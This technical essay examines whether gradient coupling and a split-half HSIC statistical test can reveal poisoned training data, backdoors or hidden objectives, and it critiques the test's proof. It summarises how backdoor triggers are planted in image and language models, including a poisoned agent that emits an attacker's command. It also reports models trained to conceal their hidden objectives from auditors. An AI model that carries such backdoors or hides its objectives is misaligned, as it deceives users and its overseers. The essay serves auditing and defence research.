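# Can Gradient Coupling Between Training Examples Reveal Poisoned Data or Hidden Training Objectives?

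## What is hidden training, and how does one training example affect another?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a program feeds the network examples, compares its answers with the desired ones, and adjusts the weights slightly each time. Most people who use a large network had no part in training it, and a developer who trains on hundreds of billions of words from the public web cannot read them all. A network may therefore have undergone hidden training, which is training on examples that its user, or even its developer, knows nothing about. The practical question is whether someone could detect hidden training by inspecting the finished network, particularly the numbers it computes on the way to an answer.

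Security teams already treat the problem as current. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), written for Microsoft, describes poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) that can let an attacker run code on someone else's machine.

A neural network computes in layers. For a given input, each layer produces a vector of numbers called its activation (many papers say "representation"). The last layer's activation is the output, for instance a score for every possible label of an image or every possible next word of a text. The loss, ℓ, is a number that measures how far the output on a training example is from the desired output. The gradient, ∇ℓ, lists the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight, so it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Training moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction, then repeats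 this with other examples. The learning rate, η, is a small number that sets the length of each step. Language models first go through this process on a huge body of general text (pretraining). Fine-tuning continues it on a smaller, chosen set of examples, for instance to turn the model into an assistant.

### Backdoors, sleeper agents and secret fine-tuning

A poisoned example is a training example that someone inserted or altered to give the model a behaviour its developer did not intend. Often the behaviour is a backdoor, which stays hidden until the input contains a particular pattern called the trigger. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) defines an attacker who may alter at most a fraction α of the training set, typically around 1%, by applying one fixed rule to the chosen examples, such as "add this pattern and change the label". For the attack to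 succeed, the trained model must respond as the attacker wants to new inputs that carry the trigger, and must perform about as well on clean inputs as a model trained on the original data. In the paper's simplest example, the attacker pastes a small red square into a few training images and labels them all "dog". The trained model then recognises a horse correctly in an ordinary picture, but labels it "dog" if the picture contains a red square.

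Ordinary testing fails here because the model behaves normally on clean inputs, and a test set without red squares contains nothing that would trigger the behaviour.

Language models can have backdoors too, and it takes very little data to create one. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) built each poisoned document from the opening of an ordinary text, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens (word fragments). They mixed these documents into the pretraining data of models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, every model learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens.

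A sleeper agent is a language model that behaves normally until a trigger appears and then pursues a different aim. Anthropic has trained sleeper agents that write vulnerable code or insult the user when the trigger is present. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that such behaviour can survive standard safety training. It also reports that adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to provoke the bad behaviour, sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers better.

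凤凰网's *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a recent example of sleeper-agent data in which researchers from Berkeley, the University of Illinois and Anthropic hid instructions in innocuous documents, such as the notes programmers attach to code changes. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text, then turned the models into command-line agents using only clean data. When a file path contained the string "anthropic", the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the attacker's command on 92.7% of test prompts. This is a lenient measure, because the researchers drew 32 answers per prompt and counted a success if any one of them contained the command. The command never appeared on ordinary requests. Not all backdoors survive clean training this well. When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining on clean text, a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German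 slowly weakened.

Secret fine-tuning, which needs no trigger, means fine-tuning a model towards an aim or trait without telling the people who will use it. This gives the model a hidden objective, which is an aim or trait acquired in training that its developer or user does not know about. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 such models for auditors to practise on. Each has one of 14 behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a secret geopolitical loyalty. For half the models, the fine-tuning data were 3,000 chat transcripts that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary conversations. Further training then taught the models not to admit to the behaviour when questioned. Researchers use the term "model organism" for a model with a flaw planted deliberately to test detection methods.

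### What a training step on one example does to another

In all three cases, the poisoned or secret examples are gone by the time anyone inspects the model. Any trace they left is in the weights and shows in how the network responds to other inputs. A first-order approximation gives the size of that effect for a single training step.

Write h(x; θ) for the activation of a chosen layer on input x when the weights are θ. One step of training on a different example, x′, changes the weights to

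θ_new = θ − η ∇ℓ(x′).

Let J(x) be the matrix of derivatives of the activation of x with respect to the weights, with one row for each number in the activation and one column for each weight. Because the step is short, a straight-line approximation describes the change in the activation well:

h(x; θ_new) − h(x; θ) ≈ J(x)(θ_new − θ) = −η J(x) ∇ℓ(x′).

The error is of order η². Gradient coupling is the effect that a training step on one example has on the network's response to another input. Only x′ has to be a training example, because J(x) exists for any input, including those not used in training.

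The chain rule splits the expression further. The loss on x′ depends on the weights only through the network's output on x′, so ∇ℓ(x′) equals J_out(x′)ᵀ g(x′), where J_out(x′) holds the derivatives of that output and g(x′) is the derivative of the loss with respect to it. With the usual loss for classifiers, g(x′) is simply the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer. The change in the activation of x becomes

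−η J(x) J_out(x′)ᵀ g(x′).

So the effect is large when the network is badly wrong about x′ and when x and x′ depend on the same weights. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) derives the same decomposition for predicted probabilities and demonstrates it on handwritten digits. One unusually large training step on an image of a "4" made the network more likely to classify a "9" as a "4", but barely changed its predictions for a "0".

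When the quantity of interest is the output itself, the middle part of the formula is J_out(x) J_out(x′)ᵀ. Each entry is the inner product of two gradients, which is the sum over all weights of the product of the two derivatives. A function that assigns such a similarity to every pair of inputs is a kernel. In *Neural Tangent Kernel*, Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) gave this kernel its name and proved that it stays fixed throughout training in the limit of infinitely wide layers, which makes training tractable to analyze. In a real network, the kernel changes as the weights change, so an auditor who computes it from the finished weights gets the current coupling, which may differ from the coupling when the model trained on the poisoned example. *Neural Tangent Kernel* also shows that as the hidden layers grow wider, each unit's activation changes less and less during training, while the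 change across all units together stays significant. An auditor looking for a mark in the activations would therefore have to look at the pattern across many units.

The effect also appears in language models. In *Rethinking Reward Miscalibration of GRPO in Agentic RL*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) took pairs of prompts and actions from ALFWorld, a test environment for agents, trained for one step on one pair and measured the probability of the other. That probability shifted noticeably, and it shifted most when both pairs had the same action. Building on a formula from earlier work, they attribute the coupling between two texts largely to the alignment of their hidden activations. In the last layer, this is because the gradient is the product of the output error and the incoming activation, so two examples with similar activations have similar gradients if their errors are also similar.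 An auditor can therefore relate coupling to something measurable, but two inputs may have similar activations simply because they resemble each other, even before any training on either.

The final activation of x is its starting value plus the sum of the effects of every training step, and the auditor sees only this total. Some of those effects may also have faded by the end of training. In Ren's digit experiment, the effect of similar digits on each other's predictions grew during training, then gradually vanished as the network approached convergence.

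### A worked example: coupled but not trained together

A model with three weights is small enough to check by hand. Its output is f(x) = w·x, all weights start at zero, the loss is ½(f − y)², and the learning rate η is 0.1. The model trains for one step on x′ = (1, 0, 1) with target y = 1. The initial output is 0, so the error f − y is −1 and the gradient is −(1, 0, 1). The new weights are (0.1, 0, 0.1).

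The output has risen from 0 to 0.2 on x′ and from 0 to 0.1 on (0, 1, 1), although the model has never trained on (0, 1, 1). It is still 0 on (0, 1, 0). The inner products of these inputs with x′ are 2, 1 and 0, and the error is −1, so the formula gives the same three changes. The formula is exact here because the output is linear in the weights.

The third coordinate can represent a trigger, and the first two ordinary content. The poisoned example x′ pairs one kind of content with the trigger. After one training step on x′, the model's output on the other kind of content changes only if the trigger is present, which makes this a simple backdoor. If training on x′ continues until the error is gone, the weights settle at (0.5, 0, 0.5), and the output on the triggered input (0, 1, 1) is halfway to the attacker's target. Testing the model on (0, 1, 0) would still not reveal the backdoor.

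Two examples can both be used in training without being coupled, because coupling depends on shared features. Suppose we return to the weights after the first step and take one step on a second, clean example, (0, 1, 0), also with target 1. The weights become (0.1, 0.1, 0.1). The two training examples have an inner product of zero, so neither step changed the output on the other example. Yet the unseen input (0, 1, 1) has an output of 0.2, the same as x′ and twice that of the clean training example. Treating a strong response as a sign of membership in the training data would therefore wrongly flag (0, 1, 1) and miss (0, 1, 0).

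The same difficulty arises in real networks, which have billions of weights and far subtler features. Coupling between two examples is evidence that the network was trained on them only if equally similar examples outside the training data are less strongly coupled.

### A note on names

"Gradient coupling" is not a settled term. Liu and colleagues use it for an unwanted effect in reinforcement learning, where rewarding a good action also strengthens a similar bad one. *Unlearning Evaluation Through Subset Statistical Independence* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) refers to "shared gradient updates and co-adaptation". Its test of whether a model was trained on a given set comes closest to the idea of detection by coupling. Ren prefers "influence", which other authors often reserve for an example's effect on the fully trained model. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) uses "interference"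 and "entanglement". *Coherent Gradients* (Chatterjee, 2020) uses the observation that similar examples have similar gradients to explain why networks perform well on new data. On that account, coupling is a large part of why learning works, and harmless examples will show plenty of it.

### What an auditor holds

How much any of this can reveal depends on what the auditor has to work with.

An auditor may have a suspect set, such as a batch of documents from a contractor or a collection of poisoned text found on the web. The auditor then wants to know whether the model trained on this set, which is close to a yes-or-no question. Zhang and colleagues' split-half test tries to answer it by looking for statistical dependence between the model's activations on the two halves of the set. This approach can't detect poisoned documents that the auditor never thought to collect.

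A developer, or an auditor with the developer's full cooperation, may have the whole training set. They then know which examples were used, but must still find the ones that do not belong, for instance by estimating how strongly training examples influence one another. Khaddaj and colleagues object that, without some assumption about what clean data or attacks look like, a trigger is just another feature of the data. They made a working trigger by pasting hats onto pictures of cats, and hats also appear naturally in photographs.

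Many auditors have only the model. A company that downloads a set of weights can run any input it likes and record every activation, but it has no training examples to test. It might learn that something is wrong, and perhaps what the model tends to do, but it cannot expect to recover the documents responsible. If the behaviour depends on a trigger, inputs without the trigger may show no change, as with the input (0, 1, 0). Sheshadri and colleagues put their auditors in this position, except that most of their planted behaviours need no secret trigger.

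An auditor can find the documents responsible for a hidden objective without working out what the objective is. The coupling formula contains examples and errors, but no term for an objective. An objective describes how all the accumulated changes from training affect the model's responses to new inputs.

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) illustrates the difference. Researchers invented 52 biases of reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. For example, reward models supposedly gave recipes higher scores for including chocolate, even when it was unsuitable. The researchers trained a model on documents describing all 52 biases, then trained it to exploit 47 of them and conceal why. The model also exploited the other five, because its objective was to please the reward model in general, which went beyond the specific behaviours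 it had practised. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing any of this. Three explained its behaviour correctly, after a breakthrough in which they found the small group of documents about the biases. The fourth team, which had no access to the training data, failed.

That result suggests that finding the relevant training data can leave little work to identify the hidden objective. Anthropic warns against relying on the result because only four teams took part, and a real model may have no small set of documents that explains what is wrong with it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) have since released an open replication of the model, with its datasets, so that others can try to find the objective.

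## Can a statistical test tell whether a set of examples was trained on?

Auditors with a suspect set and developers who carry out machine unlearning have the same question. Machine unlearning means removing the influence of chosen training examples from a finished model, for instance because someone has invoked a legal right to have their data erased. The developer then has to check that the method worked. Zhang and colleagues designed the split-half test for this check and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026 under the name Split-half Dependence Evaluation.

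The usual checks on whether a model has unlearned examples require a lot of computation or are unreliable. A developer can retrain the model from scratch without the removed examples and compare the two models, but a developer with enough compute to do that has little need for unlearning. The alternative is membership inference, which means deciding whether a single example was in the training data, usually from the model's confidence or loss on that example. The auditor needs to know what confidence or loss to expect, and often has to train imitation models on similar data to find out. Zhang and colleagues also report that these signals become weak for single examples after unlearning. Because unlearning methods typically remove 5% to 20% of the training data at once, Zhang and colleagues test the removed examples as a set.

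### Why trained examples might depend on each other

A network's weights depend on its training data, but this dependence usually can't be measured directly, because there is only one trained network and a single observation cannot establish a statistical relationship. Zhang and colleagues instead look for dependence among the activations. They reason that in a network with random weights, the activations of two examples are independent. Training on both examples makes their activations depend on each other through the weights that both helped to shape. Unseen examples did not shape the weights, so their activations should depend on each other less.

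The mathematical version of this argument uses the same straight-line approximation as the coupling formula. Let Δθ be the total change in the weights during training. It has a part that comes from the suspect set S and a part that comes from all other examples, so Δθ = Δθ_S + Δθ_rest. Training has then changed the activation of an input x by roughly

J(x) Δθ_S + J(x) Δθ_rest.

If the model trained on S, the term with Δθ_S appears in the activations of both halves of S, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the halves must be dependent. If the model never trained on S, Δθ_S is zero, and they conclude that the halves are independent. But a fixed change in the weights may not create statistical dependence, since Δθ_S also alters the activations of inputs outside the training data.

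### HSIC

The Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC) measures statistical dependence between two sets of paired observations. It is large when observations that are similar in one set tend to have counterparts that are similar in the other. Gretton, Fukumizu and colleagues, in *A Kernel Statistical Test of Independence*, applied it to passages from Canadian parliamentary debates and their translations. If two English passages resemble each other, their French translations should too.

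A kernel supplies the similarities. Zhang and colleagues use the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²),

which equals 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ determines how quickly it falls. For n pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), the matrix K holds the similarities between all the x observations and the matrix L those between all the y observations. The centring matrix H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ subtracts the row and column averages. The estimate is

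HSIC = Tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)².

The trace is the sum, over all i and j, of the centred similarity of xᵢ and xⱼ times the centred similarity of yᵢ and yⱼ.

Suppose there are four pairs of observations, and the observations on each side fall into two tight groups, A and B, that are far apart. Similarities are about 1 within a group and 0 between groups, and centring turns them into +½ and −½. If the x and y observations both come in the order A, A, B, B, all 16 products are +¼. They add up to 4, and HSIC is 4/9, or about 0.44. Reordering the same y observations as A, B, A, B changes only the pairing, but half the products become −¼ and HSIC falls to 0.

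With a suitable kernel and unlimited data, HSIC is zero exactly when the two variables are independent. In a finite sample, this estimate is above zero on average even for independent variables, so a single value means little without a baseline.

### From HSIC to a verdict

The split-half test has five steps:

1. Split the suspect set into two equal halves and record the activation of every example at a chosen layer.
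2. Pair the examples of one half with those of the other in whatever order they come, and compute HSIC.
3. Shuffle the second half and compute HSIC again, until there are 200 values.
4. Do the same for two reference sets, one that the model certainly trained on and one that it certainly did not.
5. Compare the suspect set's 200 values with those of each reference set, and give the suspect set the label of the nearer one.

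The shuffling comes from Gretton and colleagues, who used it for a different purpose. They shuffled one side of paired data to break any real pairing, so their shuffled values show what HSIC looks like when there is no dependence. The examples in the two halves of a suspect set aren't naturally paired, so it is unclear whether the split-half test measures dependence or some other difference between sets.

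For the last step, Zhang and colleagues measure distance with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which averages the Kullback-Leibler divergence of each of two distributions from their midpoint. It is zero for identical distributions and reaches a fixed maximum for distributions that do not overlap. The rule always returns one of the two labels, even for a suspect set that resembles neither reference.

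In a first demonstration, a trained network gave clearly higher HSIC values for an in-training set than for an unseen set. A Mann-Whitney U-test, which compares the ranks of two groups of numbers, gave a p-value of about 5 × 10⁻¹¹. With random weights, the two distributions largely overlapped and the p-value was 0.08. But the 200 values for each set come from reshuffling the same examples, so the tiny p-value shows only that these two sets differ, not that in-training sets generally differ from unseen ones.

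Zhang and colleagues used a toy experiment to test their explanation that examples become dependent by sharing gradient steps. Training programs normally average the gradient over a small batch of examples before each step, and they draw new random batches as training goes on. The researchers instead fixed the membership of every batch at the start. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 128 units on 10,000 points in two classes, with ten features per point and 64 points per batch. If their explanation is right, points from the same batch should be more dependent than points from different batches, even though the network trained on all of them. HSIC was higher for the same-batch set, and the gap widened during training, with a final p-value of about 2 × 10⁻⁵⁴. Zhang and colleagues read this as confirmation of their explanation.

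### How well the test sorted sets of images

To measure how often the verdict is right, the researchers ran the test on models whose training images they knew. They used four collections of small images: SVHN (house numbers), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (animals and objects in 10 and 100 classes) and Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes). They removed a random 5%, 10% or 20% of the training images and trained a classifier from scratch on the rest, repeating this with five random seeds. The classifiers were either AllCNN, a plain convolutional network, or ResNet-18, a deeper, 18-layer network. The researchers then tested sets of 400, 1,000 or 2,000 removed images, and an equal number of sets drawn from the images used for training. Unless otherwise stated, they used activations from the second-to-last layer and stopped at 80% of the planned training.

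They scored the verdicts with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of sets labelled in-training that really were, and recall is the share of in-training sets that received that label. With 5% of the images removed, the average scores were:

| Images and network | 400 per set | 1,000 per set | 2,000 per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, AllCNN | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-10, AllCNN | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
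| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.92 |

Zhang and colleagues do not specify whether they computed F1 for the in-training label alone or averaged it over both labels, and this matters for the lower scores. Because there were equal numbers of in-training and unseen sets, a rule that always answers "in-training" has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.67 for the in-training label. Averaged over both labels, the same rule scores only 0.33, and tossing a coin scores about 0.5. If the reported scores are for the in-training label alone, the AllCNN results with 400 images per set are about as good as a constant answer. Two of those results are poor on either measure, with scores of 0.50 on SVHN with 10% removed and 0.45 on CIFAR-10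 with 20% removed. The ResNet-18 scores above 0.95 are strong on both measures.

Even the best scores rest on fewer independent trials than there are sets, because the unseen sets overlapped heavily. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so removing 5% leaves at most 2,500 unseen, and any two sets of 2,000 drawn from those must share at least 1,500 images. With 20% removed, the overlap is much smaller and the score for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 was still 1.00, so the overlap probably did not produce the result.

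Later layers worked better than earlier ones, which mostly respond to general features such as edges and colours. Longer training also helped. With 10% removed and 1,000 images per set, the score for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 rose from 0.59 after a tenth of its training to 0.88 after 40% and 1.00 after 80%. Zhang and colleagues connect this with overfitting, the tendency of a network to do better on its training data than on new data. By the 80% mark, this network classified 99.9% of its training images correctly but only 73.3% of test images. The gap between training and test accuracy can't be the whole explanation, though. On CIFAR-10, it was similar for AllCNN (5.2 percentage points) and ResNet-18 (6.5), but the statistical test scored 0.66 on AllCNN and 0.95 on ResNet-18.

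The results also depend on σ. Very small values made them unstable, and very large ones made all activations look alike. The researchers set σ to the square root of the number of units in the layer, about 14 for AllCNN and 23 for ResNet-18. This rule gave too small a value for output layers with only ten units, so they set σ to 128 by hand there. They could see which values worked because they knew the right labels. An auditor would not know them and would have to tune σ on the reference sets.

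### Comparison with simpler distances

A simpler approach skips HSIC and directly compares the suspect set's activations with those of each reference set. Zhang and colleagues tried two distance measures for this on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the average kernel similarity within each sample with the average similarity between the two samples. Wasserstein distance is the least total movement needed to turn one sample into the other.

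With 400 images per set, the split-half test scored between 0.86 and 0.88, much better than Wasserstein distance (0.52 to 0.72) and MMD (0.45 to 0.63). With 2,000 images, Wasserstein distance nearly matched the split-half test, and with 10% removed it scored slightly higher (0.98 against 0.97), although Zhang and colleagues write that their test did best in every setting.

Wasserstein distance nearly tied even though it ignores dependence between examples, so the activations of trained and unseen images must also differ in their overall distribution. The difference is probably not a simple shift, because MMD was the weakest of the three methods here. *New framework for auditing machine unlearning* (Ribero, 2026) explains that MMD is good at detecting broad shifts across all the data but can miss local ones.

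The only experiment outside classification used diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. The researchers trained them on half of each of three image collections (CIFAR-10, animal faces and human faces), then tested activations from the encoder, the first part of the network. With σ set by the usual rule, F1 was about 0.8 on all three collections. Better values of σ raised it above 0.9 on the two collections of faces, but a tester would again need some way to find those values.

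### Results on unlearned models

Zhang and colleagues intended the test for comparing unlearning methods. They started from a ResNet-18 trained on all of CIFAR-10 and applied four methods to remove 10% of the images. They drew 100 sets of 1,000 removed images and counted how many the test labelled as unseen. For comparison, they also ran a standard membership attack based on the model's confidence.

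| Model | Accuracy on removed images | Success of membership attack | Removed sets labelled unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained from scratch | 93.3% | 0.30 | 94.0% |
| Random-label | 98.6% | 0.29 | 83.2% |
| SalUn | 98.5% | 0.29 | 51.8% |
| Sparsity | 90.6% | 0.42 | 53.8% |
| Unroll | 99.2% | 0.30 | 4.4% |

The membership attack gave the retrained model and the Unroll model the same score, but the split-half test separated them almost completely. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Unroll leaves the removed images' influence in place and that existing checks can make unlearning look more effective than it is.

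The first half of that conclusion is convincing, but classification accuracy, a much simpler check, also suggests a problem. The Unroll model classified 99.2% of the removed images correctly, almost the same as for the images it was supposed to retain, and well above the retrained model's 93.3%. Accuracy would not have separated Unroll from Random-label, which trains the model on random labels for the removed images, because both models still classified nearly all of those images correctly. The split-half test, however, labelled most of the Random-label model's sets as unseen. Random-label may have removed the influence of those images, or the extra training may just have disturbed their activations. This experiment cannot decide between the two, because nobody knows whether an approximate method has actually removed the images' influence.

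The rates also varied a good deal. With 20% of the images removed, the test classified 64.4% of the sets for Random-label as unseen, with a standard deviation of 23 points across repetitions. Unroll's rate with 20% removed was 7.0% at the second-to-last layer and 24.4% at the output, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as consistently below 5%. For the Sparsity method, the test scored only 0.59 on control sets of known status, so its results on the removed images are of little use.

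*Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026), which Ribero wrote with Antonin Schrab and Arthur Gretton, instead compares whole models. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10 and tried to make it forget ten images. A direct comparison with a network retrained without them flagged every unlearning method, but it also flagged other networks that had never seen the images and differed only in batch size or number of training steps. A test for any difference is therefore a poor test of whether a model has forgotten something. They then used a relative test, which rejects a model if it is closer to the original model than to the retrained one. Retrained networks passed every time. Of the unlearning methods, only one based on random labels passed, although Ribero cautions that the team used simplified versions of each.

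Both approaches favour random labels, though they were tested on different networks and with very different amounts of data to forget. The relative test needs models retrained without the suspect examples, which an auditor looking for hidden training will rarely have, while the split-half test needs only data and access to the network's activations.

### What the test needs, and what nobody has tried

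Besides the suspect set, the auditor still needs one set that the model certainly trained on and another that it certainly did not. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the developer could provide these sets, or that an auditor could require the developer to include some chosen data in training. Someone who has downloaded a model of unknown origin may have neither set. The choice of sets also affects the result. At one layer of one network, the reference set the model had trained on did not have higher HSIC values than the unseen one, so the researchers could not run the test there.

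Once an auditor has the data, the computation is cheap. Testing 100 sets of 1,000 images took about 22 seconds on one graphics card.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the test may not distinguish deliberate unlearning from ordinary forgetting. If a model trained on a set early on and later forgot it, an auditor could therefore wrongly conclude that the model had never trained on the set.

In the classifier experiments, the suspect sets were random samples from the same collections as the reference sets, so on average they differed only in whether the model had trained on them. But poisoned examples may share a trigger, a wrong label or a writing style, any of which could change their HSIC values even in a model that never trained on them. Comparing HSIC for the same suspect set in two different models might help, though Zhang and colleagues, who propose this, have not tested it. An auditor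 who had a model from before and after fine-tuning could use this comparison to hold the set's content constant.

They also ran no experiments with poisoned data or language models. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor. That is smaller than any set in the classifier experiments, where scores fell as sets shrank. The number of passes through the data is another obstacle. The test worked poorly early in ResNet-18's training, which made up to 100 passes through the CIFAR-10 images, whereas a language model in pretraining usually sees most documents only once or a few times.

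## Does that test detect dependence between examples?

The split-half test, as published, does not measure dependence between examples. Its proof contains an error, and the algorithm randomly shuffles the only link between the two halves before each computation. The average result depends on how spread out the activations are within each half. Training changes that spread, so the test can still distinguish trained sets from unseen ones, but not for the reason Zhang and colleagues give. The ICLR proceedings list their paper without a correction, and no published reply seems to have raised these points.

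### The error in the proof

In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues try to prove that HSIC is positive for in-training sets and zero for unseen ones. They independently draw one example from each half and work out the covariance between the changes training made to the two activations. Each change has a part due to Δθ_S (the suspect set's contribution to the weights) and a part due to Δθ_rest, so the covariance has four terms.

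The proof holds the split and the trained model fixed, so Δθ_S and Δθ_rest are constants and only the choice of the two examples varies. Independent quantities have zero covariance, even when multiplied by constants. Zhang and colleagues correctly use this to remove the three terms that contain Δθ_rest. But Δθ_S is also a constant, so the same step removes the fourth term.

They keep the fourth term and split Δθ_S into the contributions of the two halves, which gives four smaller terms. They use independence to drop the two terms in which the same half's contribution acts on both examples. They keep the two "cross-half" terms, in which each example receives a different half's contribution, arguing that both halves share Δθ_S. But these contributions are constants too, so the cross-half terms also vanish. Applied consistently, the argument gives zero for in-training sets, as it does for unseen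 ones.

The problem is easier to see with a single weight. Let a and a′ be the sensitivities of two examples' activations to that weight, and let c be the amount by which training changed it. In one finished model c is a fixed number, so

Cov(ac, a′c) = c² Cov(a, a′) = 0

whenever a and a′ are independent. It makes no difference which examples produced c.

Shared weights do create dependence across repeated training runs. If the change in the weight is a random quantity Δ that differs from run to run, then for two independently drawn unseen examples

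Cov(aΔ, a′Δ) = E[a] E[a′] Var(Δ),

which is generally not zero. The three-weight model gives a concrete case. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the target for x′ = (1, 0, 1) is +1 or −1. After one training step, the outputs on (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1) are either both 0.1 or both −0.1. They are perfectly correlated across runs, although the model trained on neither input. An auditor has only one finished model, and even with many runs would find dependence among unseen examples too.

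### What the algorithm computes

A faulty proof doesn't rule out a useful test, so the algorithm needs checking separately. An ordinary permutation test compares the HSIC of the real pairing with the shuffled values. Pfister, Bühlmann and colleagues (2016), in *Kernel-based Tests for Joint Independence*, give the p-value for B shuffles as

p = (1 + number of shuffled values at least as large as the real one) / (1 + B).

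*Consistency of permutation tests for HSIC and dHSIC* (Rindt, Sejdinovic and Steinsaltz, 2020) proves that the shuffled values tend to zero as the sample grows, even when the variables are dependent. The test detects dependence because the unshuffled value does not tend to zero when the variables are dependent.

Zhang and colleagues' algorithm randomly shuffles one half before every computation and keeps all 200 results. The two halves have no real pairing, so the algorithm never computes a value for one. HSIC also doesn't directly compare examples across the halves, because K and L contain only similarities within each half. The random pairing is therefore the only connection between the halves.

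The average over all possible shuffles follows from the published algorithm. Let n be the size of one half, and write P = HKH and Q = HLH for the centred matrices. HSIC is the sum of all products PᵢⱼQᵢⱼ, divided by (n − 1)². Shuffling the second half moves the diagonal entries of Q to random positions on the diagonal, so the average value at each position is Tr(Q)/n. Centring makes all the entries of Q add up to zero, so the off-diagonal entries add up to −Tr(Q), and the average value at each off-diagonal position is −Tr(Q)/(n(n − 1)). The off-diagonal entries of P likewise add up to −Tr(P). The average sum of products is therefore

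Tr(P)Tr(Q)/n + Tr(P)Tr(Q)/(n(n − 1)) = Tr(P)Tr(Q)/(n − 1),

and the average HSIC is

Tr(HKH) · Tr(HLH) / (n − 1)³.

With a Gaussian kernel, every example has a similarity of 1 with itself. If k₁ and k₂ are the average similarities between distinct examples within each half, then Tr(HKH) = (n − 1)(1 − k₁) and Tr(HLH) = (n − 1)(1 − k₂), so the average becomes

(1 − k₁)(1 − k₂) / (n − 1).

The formula matches the earlier example with four pairs in two tight groups. Within each side, two of the six distinct pairs have similarity 1 and the other four have similarity 0, so k₁ and k₂ are both 1/3 and the formula gives 4/27. Of the six possible orders of A, A, B, B, two give an HSIC of 4/9 and four give 0, so their average is also 4/27.

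Suppose a suspect set has 1,000 images, so n = 500. If the average similarity within each half is 0.60, the average HSIC is 0.4²/499, or about 0.00032. If the average similarity is 0.55, the average HSIC is 0.45²/499, or about 0.00041. It is higher in the second case because the activations are more spread out, whether or not the halves are linked.

Pfister and colleagues derived the average HSIC for independent variables, which for two variables reduces to (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)/n, plus terms of order 1/n². So the split-half test's average is essentially the HSIC expected by chance between independent variables. The test compares whole distributions, so the variation of the 200 values around their average also matters. But that variation, too, depends only on the similarities within each half, because the algorithm is equally likely to pick any pairing.

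The formula also explains why the test is sensitive to the bandwidth σ. With a very small σ, all similarities between distinct examples are close to 0 and every set averages about 1/(n − 1). With a very large σ, all similarities are close to 1 and every set averages about 0. Only values in between can separate two sets. The average also depends on set size, so a suspect set of 500 would score about twice as high as a reference set of 1,000 with identical spread.

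### The same bias in other research

Researchers have already encountered this bias when comparing networks. They often use centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is HSIC rescaled so that a set compared with itself scores 1. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a CKA of 0.976 for two unrelated sets of random vectors, with 200 samples and 8,192 dimensions. That score would normally suggest near-identical representations, but it fell to 0.001 with an unbiased estimator of HSIC. The paper attributes the inflated score to the diagonal of the similarity matrices, where each example is compared with itself.

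Real data behave similarly. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) compared the activations of two image classifiers with brain recordings of people who saw the same images, then shuffled the recordings so that they no longer matched the images. Shuffling lowered ordinary CKA only slightly for fMRI recordings and not at all for MEG recordings. Unbiased CKA was zero for shuffled data and had a small positive value for correctly matched fMRI data. Murphy and colleagues conclude that ordinary CKA partly reflects each dataset's internal structure, and they recommend shuffled and random controls.

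The unbiased estimator that Tang and colleagues use sets the diagonals to zero and adds two correction terms. Averaged over all shuffles, its three terms are proportional to

1/(n(n − 1)) + 1/((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2/(n(n − 2)) = 0.

If Zhang and colleagues had used this estimator, the average would have been exactly zero for every set, trained or unseen. The difference they observed between the averages therefore comes entirely from the bias.

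### Why the test can still sort sets correctly

The test still gave good results on ResNet-18. The two halves are random samples of the same set, so k₁ and k₂ are both close to the set's overall average similarity, k. The average HSIC is therefore about (1 − k)²/(n − 1), which falls as k rises. Where in-training sets score higher than unseen sets, their activations must be less similar to one another. There are good reasons to expect this difference.

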